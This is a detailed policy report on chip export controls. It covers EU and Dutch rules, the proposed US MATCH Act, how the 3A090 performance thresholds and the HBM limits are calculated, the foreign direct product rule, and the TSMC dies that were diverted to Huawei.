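Under the EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, anyone exporting an item listed in Annex I from the EU needs an authorisation (Article 3). The list applies to the whole Union, and the European Commission can add a machine to it. National authorities issue the authorisations, so the Commission cannot refuse to let a company export a listed machine.

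Under Article 9, a member state can control items that are not in Annex I, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for its DUV rule. Article 10 lets other member states require a licence for items on the first state's published list, but only after an authority has warned the exporter that the item may be intended for a use of concern. Without this licence requirement, a controlled Dutch machine could leave the EU through a member state with no equivalent rule.

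For years the Commission updated Annex I mainly by copying what the international regimes had agreed. The 2025 update, adopted on 8 September and published on 14 November, departed from this practice by adding items that EU states endorsed but the regimes had not unanimously agreed on (University of Liège, 2025). These entries form a new "500 series". In a code such as 4A506, which covers quantum computers, the 5 marks an EU control that no international regime has adopted, while a 0 in that position marks a Wassenaar control.

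The 2025 update covered deposition, etching and lithography equipment, electron microscopes, and the masks and protective films for EUV lithography, according to *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025), a client note by the American law firm Cooley. The update moved many controls that had existed only on some national lists onto a list that binds all 27 member states. A further update, Regulation 2026/2288, appeared on 19 November 2026 and took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the German customs software company AEB. That regulation added more chipmaking equipment under the code 3B501.

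### Do Japan and the EU restrict AI chips?

Japan, the Netherlands and the EU mainly restrict the equipment for making advanced chips. Japan's 23 items of July 2023 are all equipment. The EU's 2025 update has a heading for "advanced computing" circuits, but Cooley and the University of Liège both give as their example the field-programmable logic device, a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after buying it. Such chips can run AI models, but developers train large models on graphics processors and similar chips. Neither Japan nor the EU appears to have copied 3A090, the American entry that sets performance limits for AI chips.

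The shared entry for computers, 4A003, unintentionally covers some AI hardware. By the arithmetic above, a company would need a Dutch licence to ship an eight-H100 server from Rotterdam to Shanghai, but a server full of B300s would fall far below the limit.

This matters less than it may seem, because a dealer in Rotterdam or Osaka still needs BIS permission to send an Nvidia chip to China. But it means that control of chip exports from Europe and Japan depends largely on American law, which would not cover a European or Japanese AI chip made without enough American technology to bring it under US jurisdiction.

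### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers complain more about chipmaking equipment than about chips. On 2 April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House, with a companion bill in the Senate. The original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own controls to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

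The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, as recorded in AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, a page that tracks science legislation. The sponsors' replacement text of that month, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies more time, although some press reports still gave the 150-day deadline in November. It set out these steps, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

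- Within 90 days, American agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. One thing they have to work out is how to tell whether any "country of concern" makes a comparable machine in high volume. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- From the first day, they also ask allies that make such equipment to control it for the whole of China. They ask them to presume denial for anything going to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing machines there.
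- After 240 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that every such ally has complied or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can put this off once, by up to 60 days.
- For the countries named, the Commerce Secretary must extend American controls to their equipment. The Secretary can lift the controls once a country adopts its own, and must restore them if it later weakens them.

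The proposed law's restrictions on the listed factories would apply to foreign-made items with any controlled American content, and in some cases to any item that contains a chip made with American technology. ASML is especially vulnerable because it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, and deep ultraviolet light sources are among the components officials would have to consider. The law would expire after five years.

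The bill sat in Congress through the summer, then gained support in November during a controversy over Nvidia's AI chips reaching China. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But the text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included a version of the act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's Reuters report, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

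Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original. He said it would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. The House could vote on the bill within days, but the Senate and the president would also have to approve it.

### How the allies have answered

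The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and became blunter in the autumn. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. At the start of December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against it in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026).

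The Dutch argument is mainly about who decides on Dutch export controls. Since 2019 the Netherlands has adopted most of what Washington asked for, but each time by its own decision and under its own law. Under the MATCH Act, it would have to make that choice by an American deadline.

EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on 30 November, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing". Germany has its own interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European companies.

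The Japanese government has said much less in public about the dispute. European coverage mentions Japan mainly because its chip toolmakers, including Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, could also lose sales.

### The argument over sales

The bill's sponsors believe that American toolmakers have lost out to competitors that face looser rules. One sponsor complained in a press release from Senate Democrats that the present situation "puts American companies last".

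Sales figures only partly support this, because almost every supplier sold more to China after the controls began. ASML's annual reports put its sales there at about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of its revenue rose from 14 to 36 per cent over that period. Tokyo Electron made about a quarter of its sales in China in the year to March 2023 and over 40 per cent in the following year. But the share also rose at Lam Research, an American company, from 26 per cent in the year to June 2023 to 42 per cent a year later.

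The rise came partly from Chinese chipmakers buying early because they expected tighter rules. They were also building many factories for older kinds of chips, which most of the controls did not cover, while customers elsewhere were cutting back. The figures show that the controls left a large trade untouched, but not how much more China would have bought without them.

ASML's dependence on China has since fallen. Stanciuc, citing Politico, puts China's share of revenue at nearly a third for 2025, and IO+ more recently put it at about a fifth. The business is still large enough to explain the lobbying. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which would be most of what the company sells in China.

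ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable for DUV machines, where Chinese makers are closer to catching up than in EUV. But China was already funding its own lithography programme when it could buy DUV machines freely, so continued sales would not make it stop. The April text tries to allow for this by targeting equipment that China cannot yet make well in large numbers. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), a market research note, describes the bill's target similarly.

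### Servicing the machines already in China

A ban on new sales does not affect the machines that Chinese factories already own. These need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, and much of the work requires the maker's engineers. Without this upkeep, a lithography machine gradually loses accuracy, and the factory has to throw away more of its chips.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, which puts them at a disadvantage to Dutch and Japanese companies. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies do this work, even on machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ChinaTalk calls this a major gap and considers the MATCH Act's servicing clause a critical part of the bill.

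Šefčovič insists that European controls are effective and have "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His position is compatible with ChinaTalk's concern about servicing, because leakage would mean that controlled goods were reaching China without a licence, whereas the servicing is legal.

A servicing ban would also act faster than a sales ban. Chinese factories can stockpile machines and spare parts before a deadline, and they bought many machines before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect in 2023, but they can't stockpile visits from service engineers. The servicing clause would therefore probably hurt China's advanced chipmakers sooner than any other part of the bill, and give them the strongest motive to train their own engineers and make their own parts. The April text gives Chinese buyers up to 300 days to prepare,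 including a possible extension that would require officials, among other conditions, to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

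## How a chip's performance is measured against the thresholds

An exporter of AI chips first checks the maker's published figures against the numerical limits in entry 3A090 of the American control list. BIS set these limits in October 2022 and rewrote them a year later. Both times, Nvidia designed new chips for China that fell just below them.

### Total processing performance and performance density

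The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Running or training an AI model consists largely of these steps. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can usually multiply the data sheet's figure for operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies.

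BIS multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually handle twice as many numbers if they are half as long. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 4,992. If BIS had limited only operations per second, it would have needed a separate limit for each bit length.

The adjustment doesn't always give a chip the same score at every bit length. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, scores about 36,000 at 16 bits but about 56,000 at 4 bits, because Nvidia gave it extra capacity for very short numbers. When the scores differ, the exporter has to use the highest one.

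The exporter must also use the theoretical peak stated in the maker's manual or brochure. Makers often list a second figure, twice as high, for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. BIS uses only the figure for ordinary, "dense" data.

The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only processing dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use in their newer processes. A company therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

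### October 2022: processing power and fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied 3A090 only to chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting both directions but excluding transfers to and from working memory.

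The rules included a transfer-speed threshold because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results. The A100 reached both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 far exceeded both.

3A090 covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full processing power for AI, so in 2023 a Chinese company could legally buy a chip with the same TPP as the best one Nvidia sold to Americans.

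Slower links leave chips waiting for data during training, but engineers can partly make up for this by dividing the work differently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did so with a few thousand H800s (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that some chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

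Companies had also complained that they couldn't tell which operations to count, and BIS agreed that the old wording was ambiguous. In 2022 it had defined bit length by the longest input or output of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits, so an exporter could have argued over whether to use 16 or 32 in the performance calculation. Under the 2023 definition, bit length depends only on the numbers being multiplied.

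### October 2023: density and two tiers

BIS dropped the transfer limit from 3A090 and divided the entry into two tiers. It told one commenter that it was keeping the limit, but the published entry doesn't contain one. A limit of 150 gigabytes a second remains in 3A991, which has much lighter controls.

The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

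The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Without it, a company could sell three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, which together match one chip at the 4,800 limit. The density threshold of 5.92 puts such a chip in the upper tier if its die is 270 square millimetres or smaller. That threshold is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, nearly the size of the A100's.

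An exporter could ship a lower-tier data-centre chip to China under a licence exception by notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection, but needed a licence for an upper-tier chip. BIS did not restrict chips for other markets, such as gaming, if their TPP was below 4,800, and applied the notification procedure to those above it.

The table applies both tests to eight chips. Peak rates are in trillions of operations per second on dense data, and link speeds are in gigabytes per second. The densities of the B300 and the Huawei chip are based on estimated die areas.

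| Chip | Peak rate × bit length | TPP | Density | Link speed | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Upper tier |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered: slow links | Upper tier |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Upper tier |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered: slow links | Upper tier |
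| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Upper tier |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered: low TPP | Not covered |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | about 35 | 1,800 | Covered | Upper tier |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 × 16 | about 12,000 | about 9 | over 600 | Covered | Upper tier |

The Huawei 910C is there for comparison. Its TPP is consistent with AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which puts the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above the 910C's.

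The 2023 rule made it illegal to sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence, since both had a TPP above 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is in the lower tier only if its density is at least 3.2, so the H20 is not covered. If its TPP had been 32 points higher, a density of 1.6 would have been enough to put it in that tier.

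Nvidia kept the H20's performance density down by using the H100's large die with most of its processing power disabled. The density test therefore led Nvidia to use as much silicon for each H20 as for an H100, with only 15 per cent of the TPP.

Nvidia also designed two smaller chips to stay within the limits. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the 3.2 threshold. The L2 is denser, but its TPP of about 1,544 is below 1,600, the minimum for any of the density tests to apply.

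### Why the H20 is good at running models

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. If the memory is slow, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

To generate one token with a model of 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, a chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, enough for 57 tokens, and the H100's delivers about 3,350, enough for 48. Each token also takes roughly 140 billion operations. The H20 can do 296 trillion a second at 8 bits, enough for over 2,100 tokens, so with a single user its processor would be idle about 97 per cent of the time. The H100's much faster processor would be idle even more.

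Companies usually serve many users at once, so the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. This makes processing power matter more. In this example, the H20's processor reaches full capacity at about 37 users, and from about 44 users the H100 produces more text in total. But a chip also has to read a separate record of each conversation, which grows as the conversation does, so long conversations favour the chip with the faster memory.

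The H20 is much weaker at training and at processing a long prompt before generating an answer. In both cases the chip works on many tokens at once and does more arithmetic for every byte it reads from memory. By their rated specifications, the H100 is almost seven times faster than the H20 at this work.

Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that TPP and density do not measure memory size or speed, although both are particularly important for AI. The US government later tried to close this gap for the H20. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed, though the government later allowed sales.

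In a comment published by ChinaTalk, a reader defends leaving memory speed out of the thresholds. The reader argues that running models will make up over 90 per cent of future demand for AI computing, and that giving this market to Chinese chipmakers would pay for their work on training chips. The reader gives no evidence for the forecast, but the concern about revenue is reasonable. One weakness is that training now includes a lot of text generation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, and a chip like the H20 is suited to producing those attempts.

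### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a third part to the entry, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The bureau wrote that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to make AI chips itself. HBM is a practical target because its makers produce it separately from the processor. It makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026).

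The measure is memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes a second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

The control covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes a second from about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. Older HBM2 delivers around 2.8, and the memory chips in gaming cards deliver less than 1, so the limit separates HBM from ordinary memory. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

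If BIS had limited bandwidth alone, chip designers could have avoided the limit at little extra cost by using more and smaller stacks. Dividing bandwidth by area prevents this, much as performance density does for processors.

Some HBM can still go to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) covers memory with a density below 3.3, which in practice means HBM2. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. It must sell to the company that designed the finished chip, ship straight to the packaging site and never use a distributor. The finished chip must generally stay below the limits in 3A090.

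If the packaging company is not American or allied, it has to send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the HBM in them. If the exporter finds a discrepancy of more than 1 per cent, it must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and report to BIS if it can't.

The main gap is HBM already built into a finished chip. BIS excluded it when the chip's main function is processing, because BIS thought the limits on processors would be enough. But the H20 was below those limits, so China could import H20s containing HBM that it could not have bought separately.

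Grunewald and Akula describe a cruder use of the same exclusion. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. The companies' revenues have returned to normal, so the research firm SemiAnalysis believes the practice has stopped. This evidence is indirect, and Grunewald and Akula think the incentive to smuggle HBM remains strong. They want BIS to warn chip packagers about orders in which the memory would be easy to remove.

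### What peak figures miss

TPP describes what a chip could do if every part worked at full speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia calculates its peak rates at a "boost" clock speed, which a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Real programs also spend time waiting for memory and for other chips.

Regulators could instead run standard AI programs on each chip and time them. Del Sozzo and colleagues think such tests would measure real performance better. But a legal limit based on them would have a serious flaw, because the results depend on software. A company could submit a chip with poorly tuned software and improve the software after the sale. Raising a chip's theoretical peak after it leaves the factory is much harder, if the maker has permanently disabled the extra circuits.

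Until 2026, BIS mostly relied on makers' own figures. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell chips like the H200 to China, but required an independent American laboratory to check them first. The laboratory picks a sample from each shipment and confirms its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size and link speed. This makes it harder to pass off false specifications, but the figures are still peak values.

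Better software can also get more out of a chip that is below the limits. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for this reason that controls centred on hardware are futile. It recommends that the government track the efficiency of Chinese software through the papers, code and models that Chinese laboratories publish, which would help officials see whether their limits still work. Calling the controls futile goes too far, because many of the same techniques also speed up better chips. A company with ten times the hardware can copy a published technique and keep much of its advantage.

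The thresholds' biggest omission is the number of chips used together. BIS applies 3A090 to each chip separately, so it doesn't assess a server with eight H20s on their combined TPP of 18,944, which is higher than an H100's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify how people use chips, points out that the controls themselves can't stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips.

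BIS made it easier to use many weak chips together when it dropped the limit on transfer speed between chips. A large group of weak chips needs fast links most, and the H20 has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links as the H100, more than twice as fast as the H800's.

Combining weak chips is expensive, but less so than the gap in TPP suggests. A B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of an H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it has only about five times as much per dollar. Prices for these chips are uncertain because Nvidia rarely publishes them and large customers negotiate their own. A buyer combining weak chips would also need more buildings, cables and electricity, and some of the extra processing power would be wasted while the chips waited for each other.

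Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had one control based on the performance of a whole machine. It covers items for "supercomputers" in China, defined as systems that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations a second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20 can perform about 44 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, so around 4,500 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. But an operator could avoid the definition by spreading the racks over a larger hall, and the definition doesn't count operations on numbers shorter than 32 bits, which AI developers mostly use.

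Adding up TPP across a whole installation would be more direct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cover any group of connected chips with more processing power than 16 H100s (a total TPP of 253,184) or more memory. This approach is hard to apply to exports because an exporter knows how many chips are in an order, but not how many the customer already has or will buy elsewhere.

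### Fixed limits and moving ones

The TPP limit has been 4,800 since 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. The A100's TPP was barely above the limit, while the B300, which is five years newer, has a TPP almost 12 times the limit. If BIS keeps the limit at 4,800, the gap between the best American chip and the best one that China can freely import will widen every year.

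A fixed limit appeals to anyone who wants the United States to keep a large lead. It is also simple, and companies can plan around it. But ordinary products eventually reach it, as personal computers did under COCOM. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300. Ordinary central processors are approaching the limit too, according to *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has checked over 900 chips against the limits. CSET suspects that BIS either didn't mean to cover these processors or didn't expect them to reach the limit for years.

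One alternative is to raise the limit as American chips improve, but keep it some way behind the newest ones. The Trump administration reportedly planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, such a chip would be about half as fast as the newest one. Critics cited by AI Frontiers object that American chips are so far ahead that even old ones are better than anything China makes. The H200 has more processing power than Huawei's 910C and about 50 per cent more memory bandwidth.

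The January 2026 rule set new fixed thresholds instead. BIS agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have chosen the limits to fit existing products. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that access to the H200 cuts the gap between the best American chip and the best one available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

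The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a limit that would let American companies sell chips at most slightly better than the best that China can make in commercially relevant numbers. Officials would set the limit using TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and update it using an annual intelligence assessment. Grunewald and Akula also think that controls should depend on what China can produce in quantity.

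This proposal would catch a chip like the H20, whose strength is its memory. But it depends on secret estimates of how many working chips Chinese factories produce, which companies couldn't check. It would also loosen the controls whenever Huawei improved its chips, so Chinese officials would have a reason to exaggerate their progress.

If a control uses several thresholds and applies only to chips that exceed all of them, a chipmaker can avoid it by weakening one feature, as Nvidia did with the A800. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, the control will cover more chips that have little use in AI, such as networking chips with fast links.

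A limit on individual chips does not restrict how many China can buy, so the committee also wanted to cap China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's. To apply that cap, officials would need to know how much computing power each country has, counting chips that reached China illegally and those that Huawei makes there.

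## How US law reaches chips made abroad and the people who make them

The performance limits in 3A090 apply only to chips that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, and some of its customers are Chinese. BIS brings these chips under American law mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign-made products based on the technology and tools used to make them. An older test, the de minimis rule, is based on what a product contains.

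### American parts and American tools

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product bound for China or most other destinations is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. A €1 million German machine sold to China would be covered if it contained €300,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained €200,000. BIS sets the limit at zero for some goods, as it did in October 2023 to claim authority over some sales of ASML's older immersion machines. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control on rented computing also has no de minimis allowance.

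This rule rarely covers a chip from a Taiwanese factory, because it counts only American content inside the finished product, not any American software used to design the chip or American machines used to make it.

The United States has had a foreign direct product rule since 1959, but for decades it covered few goods. That changed with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips because they were not subject to the EAR. In May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foundry had made with American equipment or software. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, though this was partly because it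 had sold its Honor phone business.

The 2020 version depended on the buyer, but in October 2022 BIS wrote one that depends on the chip, section 734.9(h) of the regulations. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it covered chips above the 3A090 limits that were going to China if they were the "direct product" of certain technology or software subject to the EAR, or if they were made in a plant that was itself such a product or had a major component that was.

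A year later BIS extended the rule beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries that it associates with security or weapons risks. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended it worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

### A Chinese chip in a Taiwanese factory

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a data-centre chip that can do 400 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It hires TSMC to make the chip in Taiwan on a 7-nanometre process. TSMC's lawyers would work through the following steps:

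1. They calculate the chip's total processing performance (TPP): 400 × 16 = 6,400. That is above 4,800, so the chip belongs in the upper tier, 3A090.a.
2. They look at how TSMC makes it. The factory uses deposition, etching and inspection machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A single machine that is essential to production counts as a "major component" of the plant, so the chip is a direct product.
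3. They check the destination. The rule now has worldwide scope, so the chip is subject to the EAR wherever TSMC sends it.
4. They check whether this shipment needs a licence. It does, because China is a D:5 country.

TSMC would have to apply for a US license to ship chips made to a Chinese company's design from Taiwan to mainland China, even though no American company had sold the designer anything. Step 2 rarely changes the result, because BIS holds that making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools, and that exceeding the 3A090 limits without them is extremely hard.

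Step 1 is less certain. If the design could do only 90 trillion operations a second, its TPP would be 1,440 and 3A090 would not cover the chip. Until 2025 TSMC had to rely heavily on the customer's description to tell the two designs apart.

### Control by ownership

Some controls depend on who the customer is. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS also applies a direct product rule to some listed organisations. In October 2023 it did so for 13 Chinese organisations developing advanced chips, including the start-ups Biren and Moore Threads. A foundry needs a licence to supply them with any chip, however slow, made with the specified American technology or tools.

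The 2023 headquarters requirement applies to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate, and covers only advanced chips and the computers that contain them. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of worldwide licensing. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters no longer knew whether the headquarters requirement still applied. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that it did, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS also said that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice".

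Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers described it as more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). If they are right and the licence requirement never lapsed, anyone who supplied a Chinese subsidiary abroad without a licence during the year when its status was in doubt probably broke the law. Crowell & Moring advise such companies to consider reporting themselves.

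The Entity List has a gap that the headquarters requirement only partly fills. A listing covers only the organisation it names, so a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity can still buy ordinary American goods. On 29 September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the "affiliates rule". Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes how the rule extended the restrictions on organisations on the Entity List, and on a similar list of military end users, to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more. The shares of several listed owners are added together. An exporter therefore has to trace who owns a customer as well as check whether the customer is listed.

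The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea. China in turn suspended new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. For now, a Chinese company that is 60 per cent owned by a listed chipmaker can buy unlisted American laboratory equipment without a licence, provided it is not buying for its owner.

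### The dies that reached Huawei

All of these tests assume that a foundry knows what it is making and for whom. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had supposedly not supplied Huawei for four years. TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, because Sophgo had ordered a design that matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

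Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, told Reuters the next month that the number was nearly three million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two dies, so these would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions.

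The Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with its most advanced AI chips, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The law already covered the dies, because the processor exceeded the 3A090 limits and the buyer was Huawei, but TSMC lacked reliable information about the customer and the design.

BIS gave several reasons why a foundry might miss such an order. A contract may forbid the foundry to examine the customer's design files, and even with the files, its engineers may struggle to work out how fast the chip will be. The customer can also have another company package several dies into a processor that exceeds the limits. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed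 the limits, and that customers could design chips to stay just below that threshold.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 put the burden of proof on the foundry. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in 3A090.a. It also presumes that the chip is for data centres. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out, this removes an exclusion that some chips for other markets would have had. BIS based the first presumption on the manufacturing process rather than a performance figure because a foundry always knows which process it is running.

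Under the 2025 version a foundry could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- The designer was one that BIS trusted. BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others could be "authorised" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and let the foundry report on their orders to BIS every quarter.
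- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
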